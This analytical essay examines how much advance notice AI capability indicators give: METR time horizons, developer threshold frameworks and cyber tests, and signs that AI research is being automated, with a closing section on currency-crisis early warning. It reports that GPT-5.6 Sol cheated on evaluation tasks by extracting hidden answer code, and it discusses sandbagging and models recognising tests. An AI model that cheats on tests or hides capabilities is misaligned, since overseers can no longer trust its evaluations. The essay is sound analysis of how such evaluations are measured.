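METR released the enlarged task set on 29 January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. The notice about readings above 16 hours appeared on 8 May, 99 days after the release, together with the result for Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR put at "at least 16 hours". A lower bound like this can't show whether progress has continued on trend, slowed or accelerated.

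In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. The last column shows what each result would become if it doubled every 88.6 days from the date of the report.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
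|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | June 2027 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | October 2026 |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | already passed |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, citing other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible, but it means METR used the trend to help interpret the measurement. Anyone relying on new measurements to reveal a departure from the trend would have learned almost nothing.

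METR's public chart then gained no new models for months. On 6 October, Metavert found that the last logged update was dated 8 May. If horizons had kept doubling at the rate seen since 2023, they would have more than doubled between those dates. A chart without new points looks the same whether AI progress has stopped or sped up, so observers should treat a saturated indicator as missing data rather than reassurance.

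METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still did poorly on work that required judgement. The models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

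On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026, the January extrapolation's fastest row, which predicted August, was close. After two more doublings at the new rate, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about April 2027. That would be two years before the central date in METR's 2025 paper and more than a year before its 80% interval begins.

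## Capability tests before a model's release

METR's time horizon measures general ability, and someone still has to judge which horizon would be dangerous. Developers also test new models for particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network or helping make a pathogen. These pre-release evaluations are the most specific of the main indicators, but they come late.

### How an early-warning test works

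Google DeepMind (2024) has published one of the clearest designs for these tests. It defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Nobody can safely test for severe harm itself, so the company uses proxy tasks, such as hacking challenges. It sets an alert threshold on those tasks somewhat below the critical level, so that the alert comes before a model reaches it.

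The size of the gap depends on how often the developer tests and how long it needs to prepare. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alert threshold and then keeps improving until the next test. The developer therefore needs:

gap ≥ rate of progress × (time between tests + time needed to prepare)

Suppose the critical level is the ability to complete 40-hour cyber tasks, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. A developer that tests every three months and needs three more to prepare must allow for six months of progress, or 1.28 doublings, so it should set the alert at about 16.5 hours. If the doubling time then falls to three months and the developer doesn't change the threshold, its worst-case notice shrinks from three months to about 25 days.

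In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in data and methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning. A model should pass the early-warning tests while it was still at least one such interval from the critical level. How much time this gives depends on the pace of development. A sixfold increase would take about eight months if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, and less than four months if it grew 300-fold.

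Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for the full assessment when a new frontier model is first released outside the company. Google repeats it for later versions only if they are substantially more capable. If rapid progress makes the gap too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. This approach is more flexible, but outsiders can't easily check whether the gap is large enough, and they may not learn of an alert until the model is released.

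Google has also changed what the alert is meant to warn of. In 2024, one of its critical levels for cyber was the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. A model reaches the current level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google argues that its newer approach is closer to real-world harm. But two observers who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether a model had reached that level, and so date the event differently.

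Other developers' policies have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

### What Google's alerts have predicted

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both triggered Google's cyber alert, but further checks confirmed that neither had reached the critical level, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro also triggered the alert without reaching the critical level, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By October 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical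 level, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro were all false alarms if the test is whether a model reached the critical level before the next assessment. A planner who expected that level at the next release would have been wrong three times in a row. Measured to October 2026, however, the alerts gave the public at least eleven months' notice that Google's models were getting close. Calling them failures would be harsh, because Google had promised only that an alert would show what might happen.

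The alert depends on a long series of estimates. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Experts estimated what each phase cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google then used hacking challenges to judge how much a model would lower an attacker's costs.

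Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of this benchmark and none of the 13 in the second. The first version therefore left little room to measure further progress, and the second couldn't show how far the model was from solving harder challenges. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of similar ones, a score of zero would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate of about 20%.

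Changes to an alert can also make it hard to compare one model's results with the next. Deep Think, whose model card Google published on 1 August 2025, triggered Google's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but later analysis did. Google revised its framework in September 2025, and two months later Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the revised alert, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on a biology benchmark. The revision may well have been an improvement, but an outsider who saw only that the alert had stopped might have concluded that the newer model was less capable.

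### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines successive levels of danger. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws unknown to their makers, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

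A High rating can serve as an alert for a Critical one. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber in February 2026, nearly seven months before it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September. Models released after that first one, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, were also High, so the rating alone didn't show which release would be Critical.

OpenAI also gave advance warning of the High level. After testing a model released in November 2025, it announced that it would plan as though each new model could be High. A model that it treated as High followed within about three months. OpenAI had extrapolated from test scores, so it could give the warning before the model existed, but it did not specify which model or when.

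Anthropic's policy likewise links stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, and it scored highest in the comparison of twelve frameworks, at 34%. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds of this kind throughout the industry. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google and OpenAI also act when they can't rule out a dangerous level of capability. This gives earlier warnings than waiting for proof, but some flagged models will turn out to be below the threshold.

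### How much notice Astra's tests gave

The Astra case has unusually clear dates. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days and expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model on 3 September.

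The public therefore had 27 days' notice from the uncertain warning and two days' notice from the confirmed one. Even on 1 September, OpenAI declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), so anyone preparing for the release knew what to expect but not when.

Much of the danger may come later, when someone releases an open-weight model comparable to Astra, because users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights they can download. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to approved users and tries to block harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

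In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. The last two rows below are projections, calculated by adding those gaps to Astra's release date.

| Event | Date | Notice from the warning of 7 August | Notice from confirmation on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
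| Astra has the capability inside OpenAI | early August 2026 or before | none | −25 days or worse |
| OpenAI begins releasing Astra | 3 September 2026 | 27 days | 2 days |
| Comparable open-weight model, 4 months behind | about January 2027 | about 5 months | about 4 months |
| Comparable open-weight model, 7 months behind | about April 2027 | about 8 months | about 7 months |

Waiting for confirmation took 25 days, which was nearly all the notice before release but only a small part of the notice before a comparable open-weight model. A company that wants to repair its software before attackers can download such a model could probably wait for the better evidence, but one that needed to prepare for Astra itself would have had to act before confirmation.

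The open-weight dates are much less certain than the release date because they rely on an average delay for past models, and the next comparable model could arrive earlier or later than that average suggests. Skills can also spread at different speeds, as detecting and exploiting flaws did, so a planner should ask which ability the attack requires before relying on the average.

The evidence for the Critical rating was fairly direct. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a program that runs web code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

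Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control. These results closely match OpenAI's definition of Critical, though that definition requires success against "many" hardened systems and OpenAI described only a few. Turning the test results into a rating still required judgement.

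### Tests that resemble an attack

Most proxy tasks cover only part of an attack. A Google DeepMind researcher acknowledged in the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals* that the laboratory's tests modelled the threats but fell short of the level it thought would justify radical action. Developers still needed better tests at that level.

A cyber range comes closer to real conditions because the model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network, often by moving from one machine to the next. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer's range with five scenarios of light to medium difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute runs more demanding ranges. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a new version of Claude Mythos had become the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations.

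Completing a whole simulated attack is a specific signal because a single missing skill would stop the attack. That also makes the signal late. In this invented example, an attack has 20 steps, each with the same chance of success, and the first failure ends it.

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps completed | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 8 | 12% |
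| 98% | 16 | 67% |

When the model's success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, it gets twice as far through an attack but still rarely completes it. After the next improvement, it completes the attack most of the time. Counting completed attacks gives a clear signal shortly before the model becomes reliable. Counting completed steps shows progress earlier, but some models may keep getting further without ever completing an attack.

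A range also stops measuring further progress once a model completes every scenario, much as METR's tasks did. And success in a simulation doesn't establish that a model could successfully attack a real organisation, whose staff may notice and respond.

Making tests more realistic can also make them dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that some cyber tests in 2026 led to real intrusions into other organisations' systems, so the warning came at the same time as the event it was meant to precede.

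### When tests find too little ability

A test can underestimate a model if the testers give it poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions. In the earlier example, the developer set its alert at 16.5 hours to warn of a critical level of 40 hours. If its tests measure only half the task length the model could handle with better tools, the alert is triggered only when the true figure reaches 33 hours, 1.3 months before the critical level at the original pace. With tests every three months, the alert could be triggered as late as 1.7 months after the model passes the critical level.

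Google tries to avoid underestimating a model's abilities by giving it suitable tools and extra computing power during tests. It also accepts that others may put much more effort into drawing out those abilities than it puts into assessing the risk. This is a good reason for a wider safety margin, especially when thousands of users will start experimenting on the day of release.

The model a developer tests may also differ slightly from the one it releases. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then ran general capability tests and a limited set of extra ones on the final version and found no material change. This saves time but relies on the shorter tests to detect any new ability.

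Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The framework comparison mentions "sandbagging", in which a model conceals a dangerous capability. Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, according to thezvi, who found evidence both for and against this having affected its results. If a model deliberately did badly, repeating the test would not correct the error, because each score would be too low.

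Developers currently have to set their alert thresholds low enough to allow for progress between tests, preparation time and abilities that the tests fail to reveal. Each of these margins makes false alarms more likely. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out in its summary of research priorities that better measurement would let developers use smaller margins.

### A precautionary rating and a laboratory trial

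False alarms can also burden users. Astra's safeguards sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. If the Critical rating had been wrong, the safeguards would have disrupted that work needlessly. It can be hard to establish whether a precautionary rating was wrong, even with a large experiment.

In June 2025 OpenAI said its models were approaching the High level for biology and described how it was preparing. The worry was that AI might help people with little training make biological weapons. In July OpenAI gave a model that rating as a precaution, so the advance notice was about a month.

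A later randomised trial with models from the same period appears to provide contrary evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public experiment of its kind, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work relevant to synthetic biology, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Among the participants with AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

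The trial suggests that access to a mid-2025 model does not quickly turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It also shows why high scores on biology questions are a poor guide to how much a model helps with laboratory work. Google says its own tests may also be uncertain proxies for harm when the work depends on practical skills that are hard to put into words.

But only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished, and only 5 of the 76 without it. Those numbers give an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it. The result is compatible with AI making success much less likely, having no effect or nearly tripling the completion rate. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 22%.

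OpenAI's rating was also a weaker claim than the one the trial tested. A precautionary rating means that the developer can't rule out a dangerous level of help, so a trial that finds no clear effect doesn't contradict it. To overturn the rating, a trial would have to rule out any increase large enough to matter, and with biological weapons, even a modest increase in the number of people who succeed could matter a great deal.

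The trial also tested only novices, so it doesn't measure how much AI would help a biology graduate who already knows how to work in a laboratory. External testers of Gemini 3 Pro found that the model might save time for technically trained users, while less trained users gained little and sometimes did worse.

The trial provided better evidence, but its results did not appear until February 2026, about seven months after the rating. If OpenAI had waited for the results before adding safeguards, it would have released its models without them in the meantime, and the results still would not have settled whether the safeguards were needed.

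## Signs that AI research is being automated

All these estimates of lead time depend on the pace of AI progress, which could rise sharply if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Full automation, in which AI systems run the entire research process, hasn't happened, and the dates people give for it are years apart. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites a simple METR forecast in which AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

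Nobody can calculate a lead time for an event that hasn't happened. But signs of automation multiplied during 2026, so we can check whether they also became easier to interpret.

### Leading and trailing indicators

In July 2025 CSET held a workshop on the automation of AI research, with participants from AI companies, government and universities. Its report, published in January 2026, sorts the indicators into three groups:

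- **Broad capability measures** track general abilities that research probably requires. These include completing long tasks (which time horizons measure), handling "messy" work with vague goals, and learning new skills on the job.
- **Benchmarks for AI research** test parts of the work itself, such as debugging code or running an experiment.
- **Evidence from inside companies** covers how they actually use AI. Examples are the size of the tasks they delegate, how they divide spending between staff and computing, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

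Capability measures and benchmarks may give early warning, because a model can usually do a task before a company relies on it. Evidence from inside companies reflects real work but tends to come later. If AI took over research quickly, for example, it could sideline researchers before hiring figures changed. Companies also decide which figures to release and have some incentive to choose ones that attract investors.

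### The ladder

CSET arranges research tasks on a ladder, roughly in order of how hard they seem to automate.

| Rung | Typical work | Benchmarks CSET knew of |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing and debugging code, managing computing clusters | Several |
| Experiments | Setting them up, gathering and analysing data | A few |
| Ideation | Proposing experiments, working out what the results mean | None |
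| Strategy and leadership | Choosing directions, setting priorities, running whole research programmes | None |

Full automation requires AI to handle every level of research work, but evidence about the top two levels may appear only shortly before full automation, because models may show little ability there until they have mastered the levels below. Tests for the top levels are also hard to build. A realistic test of research strategy needs a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which are usually secret. If they are public, the model may have seen them in training.

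As a partial solution, CSET suggests measuring how quickly models climb the lower rungs. This helps a little, but the climb to the third rung gives only two intervals, and the last step could take much longer or shorter than either.

Some evidence about ideation has since appeared. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps its best model proposed in research sessions with the steps people had chosen. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. IFP describes a project on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. But choosing the next step is much easier than choosing what to study, and in METR's November tests, models were still weak at work that needs judgement. Models have probably started on the third rung but not mastered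 it.

### What the companies report

The best-known company figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works alone). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that at level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

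The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned its automation level, so the company was measuring its own progress with its own product. The rise in the share of tasks at level 4, from under 1% in February to 26% in July, may also overstate the change. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past that threshold.

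In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is mostly lower-level research work, since people still set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and a month later its agents still often needed human help.

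Neither figure shows how much faster research is going. Staff have given estimates, but these vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by a writer for Redwood Research, estimated with low confidence that the model made staff closer to 1.55 times as fast. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting an average gain of twelvefold. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

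### An outside measurement

METR published the first detailed outside estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

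Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate doesn't clearly contradict that. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that share, AI alone would double the pace only if the total reached 2.25 times the old rate, which is well within METR's range.

The estimate could also be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

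People outside the company would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. The blogger Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change is clear only when unreleased models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Anthropic reported a 1.7-times speed-up in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models.

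The public also learned about the acceleration late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the public found out 113 days later.

The signs of acceleration have become clearer, at least to people with internal data, but it is still much less clear whether the acceleration will lead to full automation.

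### Why both sides can explain the same evidence

Some of the workshop's participants expected more automation to lead to rapid progress to extremely capable AI, while others expected a plateau. CSET describes four ways automation might proceed. The table shows what each implies for three things a company could measure.

| Account | AI's share of today's research tasks | Pace of progress | Human researchers |
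|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Keeps rising | Keeps accelerating | Do less and less |
| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Slows as abilities level off | Do less and less |
| Fixed bottleneck | Stops short of 100% | Limited by the slowest tasks | Keep the tasks AI can't do |
| Expanding work | Keeps rising | May be very fast | Move to new kinds of task |

All four are compatible with a rising share and some acceleration in the early stages, so the 2026 figures fit every row.

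A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law shows how the fixed bottleneck works. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If AI made half the work 12 times as fast (the figure from Anthropic's staff), the overall speed-up would be 1.85 times, close to METR's estimate. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise it above 2 while the other half stayed at human speed. If AI sped up 90% of the work twelvefold, the overall speed-up would be 5.7 times. Someone who expects a plateau can therefore argue that Anthropic has nearly reached its limit, while someone who expects an explosion can argue that the limit will rise as AI takes on more tasks.

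The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint once Claude was generating much more code. People who predicted a bottleneck can cite this as evidence, while those who disagree can see review as the next task to automate. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

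CSET thinks new data may not settle the dispute, because both views include reasons why contrary evidence would be temporary. That seems right unless each side names a level and a date in advance. If progress reached three times its old pace, at most a third of the work could still be going at its old speed. That would rule out a plateau at twice the old pace, but someone could still predict one at four times.

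### Observations that would separate them

AI's share of research tasks keeps rising in three of the four accounts, so it can't settle the question alone. It is more informative when combined with the pace of progress. If the share kept rising for a year or two while progress slowed and compute grew as before, that would favour a fizzle. If the share and progress both levelled off, a fixed bottleneck would be more likely.

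An explosion and expanding work would look alike on both measures, so observers would also need to know what people were doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time. If researchers kept taking on new kinds of work that AI couldn't do, full automation would be further away than the share suggested. Anthropic's index could miss this if the company kept using its July list of tasks.

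Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra of METR prefers measures of what companies let AI do. She would track the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a company's code) that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. This would directly test whether human review is the bottleneck at Anthropic. If progress sped up after AI took over the reviews, human review had been holding it back; otherwise, the main constraint was elsewhere. The measure's weakness is that a company under competitive pressure might let AI review code before the AI was good enough at it.

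Cotra would also track how much high-level decision-making companies give to AI, which is the closest of her indicators to the top of the ladder. She wants more randomised trials of productivity because the results so far conflict. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, while a later trial suggested a speedup but had methodological problems. Trials can correct inflated estimates from staff, but they measure individual tasks, so they can't rule out a bottleneck elsewhere in the company.

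### Thresholds for acceleration

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, proposes numerical thresholds for software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data and tools but not in computing power. The danger level is three times the pace of 2020–23, which Forethought thinks would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of research tasks. The warning comes at twice the 2020–23 pace, when a developer makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause.

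The long window makes a false alarm from a few lucky discoveries less likely, but it delays the warning. If the pace starts at its old level and doubles every year, the developer would complete three years' worth of progress in 18 months about five weeks after the current pace had passed the danger level. Forethought also offers a faster version for cases where AI is very likely the cause, which requires one year's worth of progress in six months. Under the same assumptions, the developer would meet this threshold about four months before the current pace reached the danger level. Forethought recommends measuring every two months, so up to two of those four months could pass before the next measurement.

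To guard against sudden jumps, Forethought would also test models on perhaps ten research tasks. The test should be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace of AI progress would be very unlikely to fail it. Many models that pass may be harmless, but the test can give warning before progress accelerates.

METR's estimate can't be compared directly with these thresholds because it includes gains from larger training runs. If growing compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and still adds the same amount each year, software's contribution would have risen from 0.5 to 1.4 units a year, or 2.8 times as much. That would be close to Forethought's danger level, although the two figures use different starting periods and the true contribution of compute is uncertain.

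Reaching either threshold would not settle the dispute about what comes next, because doubling the pace is compatible with all four accounts and tripling it rules out only the lower plateaus. Anthropic's policy has its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Cotra wrote in November that the company appeared to have already crossed it. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". He promised the company would publish its own analysis.

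IFP sets no numbers. It suggests that a threshold could be a rate of improvement on benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered, or an outcome such as AI finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption. It describes these as illustrations, not proposals. Outcomes would be more specific thresholds, but some would already be dangerous by the time they were observed. IFP also thinks concrete thresholds could help the two sides compromise. Someone who expects a plateau below the threshold, for instance, gives up little by agreeing to act if AI crosses it.

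Outsiders have few measurements of their own. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the chip supply grows. Prices are public, but they also rise when more customers use existing models.

Better evidence exists inside the companies. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which, if published, might have been the best public evidence for deciding between the two views. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Cotra considered having companies report such information confidentially to a government agency, but she doubts that a small agency could interpret it quickly or issue a warning that others would believe. She would rather have companies publish it so that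 many researchers can work out what it means.

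## Estimating an indicator's lead time from past episodes

Full automation of AI research has no past cases, but observers can check how early each indicator signalled the many other AI capabilities that have already arrived. This is hard to do fairly because the person checking already knows what happened. Economists faced the same difficulty in predicting currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value. They have dozens of crises to study, so their work shows both how to measure lead time and how the measurement goes wrong.

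### A procedure

1. Define the event and date every case of it. The definition should select the cases by rule, such as "the first public model to score 50% on each benchmark in this list", so that nobody has to judge which ones mattered.
2. Choose the indicator, the alarm threshold and the warning window without looking at the outcomes. The window is the longest time that can pass between an alarm and an event if the alarm is to count as correct.
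3. For each past date, rebuild the data vintage, which is the dataset as it stood then, before later additions and corrections.
4. Go through the dates in order and record the first alarm in the window before each event. Use the date when the data became public.
5. Apply the same rule to periods in which no event followed.
6. Report every lead time, along with the missed events and the false alarms.

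Suppose an indicator with a 24-month window gives its first alarm 20, 11, 9 and 2 months before four events and misses a fifth event. It also gives an alarm in three of ten periods without an event. The average lead time is 10.5 months, or 8.4 if the missed event counts as zero. Neither average shows that someone who needs six months to respond would have been ready for three of the five events and would have prepared needlessly three times.

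### The signals approach to currency crises

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a warning system that became known as the signals approach. It monitors a set of economic indicators, each with its own threshold. When an indicator crosses its threshold, it signals that a crisis may come within 24 months.

Each country's currency crises are dated with an index that combines the monthly fall in the currency's value with the monthly fall in foreign reserves, weighted so that the two parts are equally variable. The index includes reserves because governments can defend a currency by spending them. A month counts as a crisis when the index is more than three standard deviations above its average.

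The thresholds are percentiles of each country's history. An indicator might signal when export growth is in the lowest 10% of months for that country. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, calculates that this cutoff is −0.8% in Korea and −6.5% in Mexico.

Every month then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
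| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart chose the threshold that gives the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

The first bracket is the false-alarm rate and the second is the sensitivity. An indicator with a ratio of 1 signals equally often whether or not a crisis is coming, so it is useless. The ratio also shows how much a signal should change an observer's mind:

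odds of a crisis after a signal = odds before it ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

In Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), *Early Warning System*, the best monthly indicator of currency crises is the real exchange rate, which adjusts a currency's value for inflation. It signals when the currency has become unusually expensive compared with its trend, and its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.22. About 27% of months in the data fell within the 24 months before a crisis, which is odds of 0.37. Dividing by 0.22 gives odds of 1.7 that a crisis follows a signal, or a probability of about 63%, close to the observed 62%. For banking crises, the same indicator has a ratio of 0.35, but only about 10% of months preceded a crisis, so a crisis followed only 24% of its signals.

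The table gives their results for some of the currency indicators.

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Share of crises called | Chance of a crisis after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.22 | 58% | 62% |
| Stock prices | 0.46 | 66% | 48% |
| Exports | 0.51 | 80% | 42% |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 89% | 32% |
| Gap between lending and deposit rates | 1.32 | 63% | 24% |

In a larger set of indicators that Edison examined, the real exchange rate had the most reliable signals, ranking first by noise-to-signal ratio, but it missed two in five crises and ranked fifteenth by the share of crises it signalled. It gave signals in many of the months before some crises and in none before others. The ratio counts months, so a long run of correct signals before one crisis can make up for missing another. A study of lead time should therefore count each crisis once.

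### How the window affects lead time

A measured lead time cannot exceed the warning window, and researchers have little basis for choosing the window's length. Edison describes the choice of 24 months as somewhat arbitrary. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) uses four quarters. A signal 18 months before a crisis therefore counts as correct with the 24-month window but as a false alarm with the four-quarter window.

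A long window can also make a worthless indicator appear to give plenty of notice. Suppose an indicator signals at random in 10% of months. It will signal at least once in the 24 months before 92% of crises, and its first signal will come an average of 17 months ahead.

*Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 2000) found clear signs of distress up to 18 months before the Asian currency crises of 1997. These signs were better evidence than a random signal because several parts of these economies were in trouble at once, and almost no crisis in the study's 20 countries had followed a single bad shock. The 18-month lead time would not be strong evidence by itself. Researchers can check a lead time by applying the same rule to randomly chosen dates when no crisis occurred. If the "lead times" to those dates are just as long and just as common, the indicator gives no warning.

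Most of the indicators measure changes over 12 months, so their signals tend to come in runs, which makes the random example only a rough guide. A comparison with real event-free dates would account for these runs.

### Predicting the Asian crises from 1996

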